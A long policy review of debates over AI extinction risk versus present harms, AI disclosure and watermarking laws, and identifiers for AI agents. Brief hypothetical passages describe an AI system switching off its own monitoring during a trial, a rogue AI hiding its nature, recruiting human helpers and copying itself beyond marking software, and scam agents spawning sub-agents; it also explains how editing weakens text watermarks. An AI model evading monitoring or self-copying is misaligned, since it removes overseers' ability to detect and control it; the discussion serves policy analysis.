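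AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, objects to the reasoning for prioritizing extinction risk. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but criticize longtermism, which they describe as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that if one multiplies even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a virtually infinite number of future people, no violation of anyone's rights today can outweigh it. They write that near-term and long-term work could inform each other in theory, but not while "one framework is designed to override the other".

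This is a fair objection to some philosophers, but a legislator doesn't have to reason as they do. A calculation like Shulman and Thornley's, which counts only what living people would pay for their own safety, leaves room in the budget for other things. Rights are harder to include, because a cost-benefit test has no natural place for a rule that employers may not discriminate, whatever the savings. Loi and colleagues are right that this omission matters.

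### An answer to *Nature*

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It called stories about existential risk fearmongering, compared them to a magician's sleight of hand, and said the idea of an all-powerful machine helps tech firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes these lines in *Big bang, low bar* and accuses the editors of forgetting the basic safety rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can ignore it.

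Hospitals and courts both set the burden of proof according to which mistake would be worse. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one can be fatal, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price argues that wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could kill eight billion people, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to dismiss it. He uses commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from a technology that threatens the species. By that standard, an editor would need to be confident that the risk is lower before setting the concern aside, and Price doubts that Nature had the expertise to be so sure.

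Price seems right that the danger shouldn't be dismissed. But his principle shows when a risk deserves attention, not how much, and the critics were mostly complaining about the amount. Price acknowledges that time and money are finite, and recommends that people who work on near and distant risks cooperate to avoid wasteful specialization. That is sensible advice for a research institute, but it doesn't help a committee chair with time for only one more hearing decide which risk to cover.

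### What the public makes of it

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether talk of extinction dulls concern about present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

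Hoes and Gilardi assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news, but they had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

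In the first experiment, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various harms "or be capable of causing" them. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely an outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. The third experiment included all these measures. The table shows how people who had read the extinction headlines differed from the control group. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The values here are adjusted for the number of tests, because running many tests will produce some low p-values by chance.

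| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
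| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one did. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In June, with a larger American sample, the effect disappeared. The other ratings of immediate harm rose or stayed the same. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

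This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim about the public, but weaker evidence against subtler versions. Participants read five headlines once, which is very different from years of alarming coverage. They could also give both extinction and deepfakes a nine, whereas a legislature has to decide which bill comes first. Finally, the scale seems to capture differences in severity poorly. People gave existential and immediate harms about the same score for impact, though an existential catastrophe would be incomparably worse than a biased algorithm.

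In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as if they were people, is about right in concluding that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but leave open the effects on official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

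People who campaign about extinction complain instead that the public doesn't stay interested. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilization. The psychological reasons they suggest are that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't easily connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, campaigners may win more support for a rule against extinction by talking about present harms, whereas critics feared that talk of extinction would draw attention away from those harms.

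Search data offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were more common after the warnings of spring 2023 than in the months before. This makes a sharp loss of public interest in present harms unlikely, but it doesn't show that the warnings helped, because interest in AI in general was growing after the release of ChatGPT.

### Lawmakers, experts and money

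The claim about lawmakers is harder to test because nobody can observe which bills a legislature would have passed if no one had mentioned extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation and child sexual exploitation material. A Lords committee nevertheless declined to rule out catastrophe. The same article criticizes both camps for thinking mainly of rich countries, citing Kenya, where misinformation was already a serious problem before large language models.

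Loi and colleagues give an example of direct influence. In 2022 Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, placed a fellow named Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction had access to Congress, but not that Katz or Heinrich neglected present harms. Establishing crowding out would require identifying a hearing or bill that was displaced.

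Government actions in late 2023, when official interest in extreme risk was near its height, give mixed evidence of crowding out. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered biological weapons and very large models, but also discrimination, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs. At Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four round tables about risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control, and only one with effects on society, which looks more like crowding out. The British government said that other international bodies and national laws were already dealing with present harms. An international summit may also be a better place to discuss an engineered plague, which would cross borders, than a biased hiring program, which a national employment regulator can investigate.

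Two American states that passed frontier AI laws also legislated on present harms, which suggests that the frontier bills did not use up the time other AI bills needed. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the state's frontier law in September 2025 and, two weeks later, a law on companion chatbots, which people talk to as if to a friend or partner. New York enacted a law on AI companions in the same year as its frontier law. Newsom did veto a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots that autumn, but he said it might keep minors off such products altogether, a reason unrelated to extinction.

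The comparison covers only two states, and it has another weakness. Legislatures with large staffs and an interest in technology probably pass more AI laws of every kind, so California might have passed even more laws on present harms without its frontier bill. Still, a severe shortage of legislative time should be easiest to see in these two states, and the comparison doesn't show one.

The International AI Safety Report is a clearer case of displacement among experts. In 2026 it narrowed its scope to frontier risks and dropped bias, privacy and copyright. Whether readers lose anything depends on how well other bodies cover those subjects.

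Concern about extinction might also draw money away from work on present harms. Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to research on the safety of AI systems, according to Loi and colleagues, who think such funding crowds out attention to nearer risks. But funders of work on present harms didn't withdraw. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after the extinction statement. The institute that Gebru founded received $1 million over three years and then $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work mainly on present harms. The two kinds of research seem to have drawn on different donors, at least in those years, so funding for one did not necessarily reduce funding for the other.

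Governments' shift away from extreme risk after 2023 may be the best evidence on whether concern about extinction crowds out attention to present harms. If it did, bias and surveillance should have received more attention after the shift. Instead, governments turned largely to investment and the adoption of AI. This is one episode with many other causes, including a change of government in Washington, but it suggests that economic growth was the main competitor for ministers' attention, and that people worried about bias and people worried about extinction both lost ground to it.

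### Who gains from the warnings

Nature's editors suspected that fear of AI suits the companies that build it. The argument is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which then distract people from the harms AI causes today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds each step doubtful. It offers a simpler explanation for the first, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the accelerated spending then made more people worry about existential risk. On the second, more investment need not reduce concern about present harms, since those harms also damage a company's brand.

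The paper takes more seriously the argument that technology executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well draw attention away from current harms. Loi and colleagues explain why extinction would be a convenient subject for these executives. Their companies lose nothing by warning about it if AI stays under control, and profits won't matter if everyone dies. Either way, a company can look responsible by paying for research on future systems without changing a product that manipulates its users now.

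That argument overlooks what some of the executives asked for. OpenAI wanted licensing in 2023, although some critics reply that licensing protects large firms from smaller rivals. Companies can use the opposite argument just as easily. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer challenges. A vice president at Google co-wrote the Noema essay, but that is not evidence for or against its argument. Price notes that people with interests at stake often attack the motives of whoever brings a warning, and that good procedures filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

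The suspicion has more force when applied to how a rule is designed. A bank that must disclose that its assistant is a machine has little to decide, but a developer that must publish a plan for avoiding catastrophe can choose much of what the plan contains, because there is no agreed test yet for whether an AI system might escape control. Fear of extinction isn't the only cause of this problem, but the problem is hard to avoid when legislators write rules for poorly understood dangers. Of all the critics' claims, this one should worry supporters of frontier disclosure most, though better drafting could partly answer it, for example by letting a regulator set the questions that plans must address.

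### Present harms as part of the larger risk

Some researchers think both sides are wrong to treat the two kinds of harm as rivals. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the philosopher Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that might not destroy humanity's future itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might leave most of the world alive but still push governments to build more dangerous biological weapons.

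AI could act as a risk factor through ordinary products. Social media companies use AI to choose what people see, and they make more money when people stay longer, which favors angry and misleading posts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, false stories about vaccines spread widely on these sites. In a deadlier pandemic, the same distrust could stop people from accepting quarantines or vaccines. Deepfakes add to the problem by making lies convincing and by letting guilty people dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also describe how an AI arms race could raise the chance of nuclear war and tempt developers to skip safety work, and how cheap surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power forever. That would count as an existential catastrophe, though not as extinction.

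None of these routes requires an AI system smarter than a person. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any route adds to the risk, and the amount could be very small. Almost every social problem makes a country slightly worse at handling emergencies. If that is enough to make a problem an existential risk factor, the label doesn't help in choosing which problem to work on.

They also give a reason to doubt Richards and colleagues' claim that a focus on extinction hampers work on known harms but not the other way around. During Covid-19, some writers warned that governments were so focused on the pandemic that they were neglecting climate change and the spread of nuclear weapons. Urgent problems can crowd out distant ones too, and this is probably the more common failing, since voters notice present harms but rarely thank anyone for preventing a disaster.

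*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) goes further and argues that present harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe. Most writing about AI and extinction focuses on what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the world's resources. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken a society's ability to recover until a shock it would once have survived causes it to collapse permanently.

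Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary world in 2040. Personalized propaganda has made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each of these problems looks manageable on its own, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets collapse, rioters fill the streets, and governments can't organize a response because people no longer believe anything they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

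Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse might be worldwide, but a much weaker reason to think that it would be permanent. The pandemic is an awkward example because most of the disrupted economies recovered. Even a permanent collapse, though an existential risk, is not necessarily an extinction-level one, so the scenario may seem irrelevant to someone concerned only with extinction.

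A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring, which would measure how harms combine and detect early signs that a society is nearing a threshold. If that is feasible, it matters for narrow rules such as California's, because many small breakdowns in different places would never meet the state's single-incident threshold. A legislator who accepted the accumulative view would want reports of minor incidents, collected over years from many kinds of system, and would care less about how much computation went into each system.

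### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Legislators can vote without first settling any of this. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a rule but disagree about why it is right. They recommend such agreements when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute looks impossible to resolve soon. Their leading example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

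Stix and Maas also draw lessons from earlier technologies. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defenses kept to a few concrete policy goals and contributed to the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. In nanotechnology, by contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between two prominent researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, gave the field a reputation for being irreconcilably divided, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to influence policy. They fear that lawmakers will treat a divided AI community as a set of interest groups and listen to none of them.

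For AI, they suggest cooperation on disinformation, military uses and the publication of research that criminals could misuse. Limits on covert manipulation might appeal both to someone worried about present harms, because it exploits consumers today, and to someone worried about the distant future, because a regime that controls what people believe could make its values permanent. In their TIME essay *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan also argue for discussing present harms alongside extinction, because they think work on current problems could help prevent the larger threat.

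Such agreements can break down. Stix and Maas warn that people who never discuss their reasons may not notice where their agreement stops until AI changes and a new case divides them. People can also agree on words too vague to require anything. Everyone supports "responsible AI development", for example, but the phrase doesn't commit anyone to particular safety tests, as a certificate requiring them would.

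### Does the rule fit the harm?

Agreement doesn't make a rule effective, either. The pause letter and its critics both wanted watermarks, but Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) report in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that it is heavily disputed whether anyone can reliably watermark AI output, especially text. They propose a more demanding test for disclosure, registration, licensing and audits. A proposal can fail because it doesn't match the harm, so companies could obey it in full and leave the danger much as it was. It can also fail because its aims conflict, so progress on one sets back another. They are skeptical of any rule that promises safety, fairness, accuracy and privacy at once.

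Guha and colleagues use biological weapons as their main example of a mismatch between proposed AI rules and the risk they are meant to reduce. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that chatbots had taken an hour to give students without scientific training the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to make them. The study received wide press coverage while people were calling for registration and licensing of language models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. If the information is already public, controlling the models does little, and governments might do better to monitor laboratories and suppliers of raw materials.

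OpenAI's o3 can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, which an encyclopedia can't, so a rule aimed at models now fits the danger better than it did. The question is still a good one, because to answer it a legislator has to compare the model with the other things a terrorist would need.

A duty to report serious incidents confidentially to a regulator can help with both present harms and extinction risk, provided that the regulator can act on what it learns. Suppose a developer discovers that its shopping assistant has been talking customers into giving up their passwords, and that another of its systems switched off its own monitoring during a trial. The first report would help the regulator stop a fraud, and the second would be evidence on whether people are losing control of AI. The two aims don't conflict much, because the same form can cover both kinds of incident. The main risk is that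 the regulator will miss the few reports about loss of control among thousands of consumer complaints, and separate reporting channels could reduce that risk.

The disclosure of training data and model architectures that Gebru and colleagues asked for is harder to justify when developers of frontier models must make it public. It would help address present harms, because artists could find out whether a company had taken their work and researchers could look for biased data. But a detailed public account of how to build one of the most powerful models would also help other people build one, including people who would leave out the safeguards. For someone who fears extinction, the rule could increase the very risk it is meant to reveal. Filing the details privately with a regulator would ease this conflict, but artists would then have to trust an official to check on their behalf.

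## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

Both sides of the 2023 dispute over the pause letter wanted people to know when they were looking at something a machine made. Lawmakers have since imposed two duties that serve this aim. Whoever runs a chatbot must tell people that they are talking to an AI, and companies must mark what their systems produce, either with a visible label, such as a caption under a synthetic photograph, or with a hidden mark that only software can read.

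### Four laws

Governments disagree about who should disclose, and to whom. The table compares two California statutes, *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) and *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), with Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025).

| Law | Who must disclose | To whom and when | Penalty | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
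| California's bot law | Anyone who would otherwise be using a bot to deceive people into a sale or a vote | The people the bot contacts; no set moment | None in the law itself | July 2019 |
| California's companion chatbot law | Companies that offer chatbots for companionship | Users who could mistake the chatbot for a person; known minors in every case, with reminders every three hours | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | January 2026 |
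| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers; also professional users who publish deepfakes or certain texts | Anyone who meets the system or its output, at first contact at the latest | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026; December 2, 2026 for hidden marks from older systems |
| China's labeling measures | AI services, online platforms and people who post synthetic content | Viewers, through a visible label; platforms, through data in the file | Set by other laws | September 2025 |

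California's bot law is the narrowest of the four. It applies only when someone uses a bot with the intent to mislead a person about both the bot's identity and the content of its messages, in order to sell something or influence a vote. It doesn't prohibit using a bot to befriend a lonely widower or to talk a laboratory technician into giving up a password. Nor does it require platforms to look for bots. The Assembly passed a bill to revise the law in 2025, but the bill stalled in a Senate committee that August (LegiScan, *CA AB410*, 2025).

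The companion chatbot law addresses a different harm, emotional dependence on a program. An early draft, as described by California Assembly committee staff, would have required a notice to every user at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. In the final version, only known minors get the reminders, and adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would be fooled into thinking the chatbot was human. The law firm Skadden notes in *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) that the legislature didn't explain how to apply this test, and that companies may want to show the notice anyway because users can sue.

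A notice that a chatbot is a machine does nothing for someone who already knows that. In September 2026 California added a law that limits the time minors may spend with chatbots and makes operators alert parents to threats of self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that legislators named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. Reminding Raine that ChatGPT was a program would probably not have helped.

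Article 50 has no test of intent or purpose. Developers must build AI systems so that people who deal with them directly learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. They must also put a machine-readable mark in synthetic text, images, audio and video. Businesses and other professional users must openly disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, according to the law firm COBALT's guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Act exempts such text if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it, so a newspaper need not disclose that a machine drafted an article its editor has checked.

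The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave developers whose systems were already on the market before August 2 another four months to add hidden marks. It also postponed many rules for high-risk systems by a year or more. When the grace period ended on December 2, a ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes without consent also took effect, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reports. The ban makes sense because labeling a sexual picture as fake does little for the woman whose face is in it. Content published before the labeling duties began needs no label, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

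California also delayed its AI Transparency Act, which requires large services to mark synthetic images, video and audio. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), legislators moved its start to August 2, 2026, and extended it to large platforms, sites that host AI systems, and makers of cameras and other recording devices.

China requires the most of platforms. An AI service there must write its name or a code into a file's metadata. When someone uploads the file, the platform must check for this metadata and add a visible label if it finds it. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made. If the platform's own software finds traces of AI, the platform labels the content as suspected AI-made. Users can ask for a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labeling it, and the service must then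 keep a record for at least six months. That record makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also lets the authorities find out who made a picture.

### How to hide a mark in words

A watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words, because text, unlike an image file, has no room for hidden data. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes a simple way to do this.

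A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. For each new token, the watermarking software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into two halves. It then makes the tokens in one half a little more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can recreate the splits and count how many favored tokens the text contains.

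In text by a person, about half of the tokens will be favored ones, purely by luck. The detector measures how far the count is from that:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

G is the number of favored tokens, T is the total number of tokens, and z is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations. A human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favored ones, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the software raises the number to 140, z is 5.7, and the chance that a person would use that many by accident is below 1 in 100 million.

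Editing weakens the evidence quickly. Suppose someone rewrites the second half of the passage. The first half still has 70 favored tokens out of 100, but the new half has only about 50, so the total falls to 120 and z to 2.8. About 1 human text in 350 would score that high. A university that set its cutoff there and checked a million human-written essays would wrongly accuse nearly 3,000 students. Scattering the same number of changes through the passage weakens the evidence more, because each new token also alters the split for the token after it.

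Watermarks are hard to detect reliably in short texts, even when nobody edits the text. An unwatermarked message of 20 tokens will contain 14 or more favored tokens by chance about once in 17 times. Watermarking also works only where the model has several good words to choose from, which it doesn't after "The capital of France is".

Big companies now use marks of this kind. Search Engine Journal reports that about 190 organizations had signed the EU's code of practice on marking by the end of July 2026, and that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had joined the part for developers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary and that signing it doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. Anthropic also signed. Its new Claude models use a version of Google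 DeepMind's SynthID-Text worldwide, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026). SynthID-Text also relies on a secret key, but it chooses among candidate tokens through a kind of tournament instead of favoring half the vocabulary.

Some critics said that watermarking text by nudging a model's word choices must make its writing worse. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. But many scam messages and social media posts are shorter than that, so text watermarks won't be much use against some of the most common kinds of deception.

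### What a mark can prove

The mark in Claude's text carries no information about the user, so an investigator can't use it to find whoever asked for the text. It also doesn't prove that the ideas came from a machine. A press officer who writes a statement and asks Claude to tidy or translate it may end up with a marked document, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns. The AI Act exempts tools that only help with standard editing, but the mark doesn't show how much of the work was editing.

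A missing mark proves even less. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes in *Claude Text Watermarking* that moderate to severe editing can remove the mark, as can rephrasing by a model that doesn't add one, though the text may get worse. Marking happens while the model runs and requires no retraining, so somebody who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can leave the step out.

Guha and colleagues conclude from research in other fields that disclosure works best when people can understand it, act on it and verify it. A chatbot's notice is easy to understand. Whether people can act on it depends on their alternatives. For example, a bank customer who learns that the assistant is a program can use that information if the bank also has a person to call.

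Hidden marks are worse at helping people understand that they are dealing with a machine. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg observes in *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* that Claude's users see no label and can't turn the mark off. Somebody has to run a detector and show readers the result. China's measures assign that job, while Article 50 leaves much of it to cooperation between companies.

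In discussing verification, Guha and colleagues compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels. American officials had largely stopped testing foods at random, and government auditors concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend mostly on the food industry. A watermark is easier to check than a nutrition label, since anyone with a detector can test it. But no detector can be used to prove that a person wrote an unmarked text. Programs that look for a machine-like style instead of a watermark have proved inaccurate and biased against non-native English speakers.

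Guha and colleagues also warn that people may tire of labels and ignore them, as Europeans do when they click away cookie notices. They add that labels could give false assurance. If a law gets most honest people to label their AI-generated content, viewers may be more likely to believe a forger's unlabeled video.

### Do labels change minds?

Disclosure can strongly affect whether people deal with a machine at all. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or from a chatbot, which disclosed that it was a machine in some calls. The undisclosed chatbot sold as well as skilled workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by more than 79 percent. Customers were curt and bought less because they thought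 the disclosed chatbot knew less and cared less. They may have missed some good offers, but they were entitled to make that choice.

The result also explains why companies don't disclose voluntarily. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text after a survey found that almost 30 percent of users would use ChatGPT less if it did. A law that binds every large company removes much of the disadvantage of disclosing.

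Labels have a weaker effect on what people believe. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 Americans and Britons. Labeling a headline "AI-generated" lowered participants' ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it. The effect was a third as large as that of labeling a headline false, and it applied to true and false headlines alike, whether people or AI had written them. Participants had assumed that "AI-generated" meant no human had supervised the work.

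Disclosing that an AI wrote a message may not make it any less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI with expert knowledge had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. On average, the messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

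Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) found something similar with video in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, even if they had read a warning that the video was fake and believed the warning.

The finding by Gallegos and colleagues doesn't show that people are foolish, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. These experiments also test one message at a time, so they can't measure the benefit of labels that matters most for the larger claims about democracy. Suppose 10,000 accounts claim to be parents who oppose a new school. If each account were labelled as a machine, the town council would know that there was no crowd of angry parents, even if every argument remained as persuasive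 as before.

### Counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the boldest of those claims in *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic. He compared programs that pass as human to forged banknotes and called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". If there are enough forgeries, people stop trusting money, and Dennett argued that people who can't tell whom they are dealing with will likewise stop trusting one another. Whoever controls the most convincing fakes, he argued, will control everyone's attention, and democracy would not survive this because it depends on the informed consent of citizens. He wanted severe penalties both for making counterfeit people and for passing them on. He also wanted watermarks that phones and computers would detect, much as photocopiers recognize a pattern on banknotes and refuse to copy them.

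The historian Yuval Noah Harari reached a similar conclusion in The Economist in April 2023, where his first proposal was to make AI systems disclose that they are AI. He argued that laws, money and religions all depend on stories people tell one another, so a machine that masters language can change a society even if it has no body or mind of its own. He described democracy as a conversation that bots could ruin. People who argue politics with a bot waste their time, because it has no opinions to change, and they also help it learn how to change their own.

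Three months later Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, a prominent computer scientist who fears losing control of AI, put the same idea before a US Senate subcommittee. Russell asked for an absolute right to know whether one is interacting with a person or a machine, along with far more drastic measures. These included a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, especially if connected to nuclear weapons, and a kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves.

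Dennett and Harari have a good case that mass impersonation threatens more than individual consumers. A public that can't hold a real debate will also find it hard to agree on rules for dangerous AI, which makes impersonation a risk factor in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's sense. It is much less certain that impersonation would end democracy. People lived with forged letters, paid crowds and anonymous pamphlets long before chatbots, and they may learn to rely more on meetings, known reporters and friends. The persuasion experiments also pose a problem for both writers, because if machines persuade people just as well after identifying themselves, disclosure would stop the impersonation but leave much of the influence they fear.

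Dennett's comparison with money also shows where enforcement is weak. Central banks issue all genuine notes, and shops can check a note against known features, but people have no equivalent issuer. A disclosure law therefore depends on bot operators to comply, and those with the most harmful plans have the least reason to do so. A foreign intelligence service can run a downloaded model without any mark or notice. The law is still of some use against it, because platforms can delete undisclosed bots without proving that each one lied, but they have to find the bots first.

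Vermeer lists persuading human helpers and staying hidden among the things an AI would need to do to kill everyone. A rogue system wouldn't disclose that it was an AI, whatever the law required. Hidden marks are more promising, because separate software adds them and the model doesn't control that software. If a system running on its developer's computers wrote to a laboratory while posing as a scientist, its emails could carry the mark, and a laboratory that checked for it might notice. The protection would end once the system copied itself to a computer without the marking software.

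A rule written with this danger in mind would differ from California's 2018 law. It would cover every purpose, since recruiting a helper is neither a sale nor a campaign, and it would apply to AI agents that write to strangers as well as to chatbots that people choose to visit. Article 50 already does both, although European lawmakers adopted it to protect consumers and rights and to support the single market. Concern about extinction therefore adds a reason to make this kind of rule broad, but doesn't require a separate law. Credentials that identify an agent and the person responsible for it would go further than disclosure.

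No version of the rule reveals how dangerous a system is. A chatbot that tracks parcels and one that can guide a novice through a virology protocol give the same notice, and their output can carry the same kind of mark. A regulator needs the developer's test results to tell how dangerous each one is.

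## Identifying AI agents and the people responsible for them

A notice that an agent is an AI doesn't show which agent it is. Suppose a hotel receives 1,000 bookings in an hour from agents that all identify themselves as AI. Some may be working for a travel company with a large group, some may be working for a prankster, and some may be malfunctioning. They may even all run on the same model. The hotel can't tell from the notices which bookings to cancel or whom to bill.

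*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently if their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one of them. The identifier would work much like an aircraft's tail number, which lets an accident investigator find the maintenance history of a particular Boeing 747.

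Websites can already partly identify an agent from the account it uses, the access key its software sends, and its IP address, the number that locates a device on the internet. But an account usually identifies the user, not which of their agents is acting. An access key works at a single service, so it can't link what an agent did at a bank to what it did at a shop. An IP address can change, and several people may share it.

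### What an identifier contains

In the simplest version, an identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The system part changes when a company replaces the underlying model or a customer retrains it. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers start by linking the identifier to the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving it, and the identifiers of any instances that created this one or that this one created.

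Those last links are useful because an agent can divide a job among other agents. In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, someone sets up an agent to run telephone scams, and it starts several more agents, some through other AI companies, to make the calls. The phone company stores each caller's identifier with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user. The researchers concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so identifiers might only save time.

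*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. The card could list the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it. Different parties would see different parts of the card. For example, a shop may only need to know that an agent is allowed to spend $500, while a court may need the user's name.

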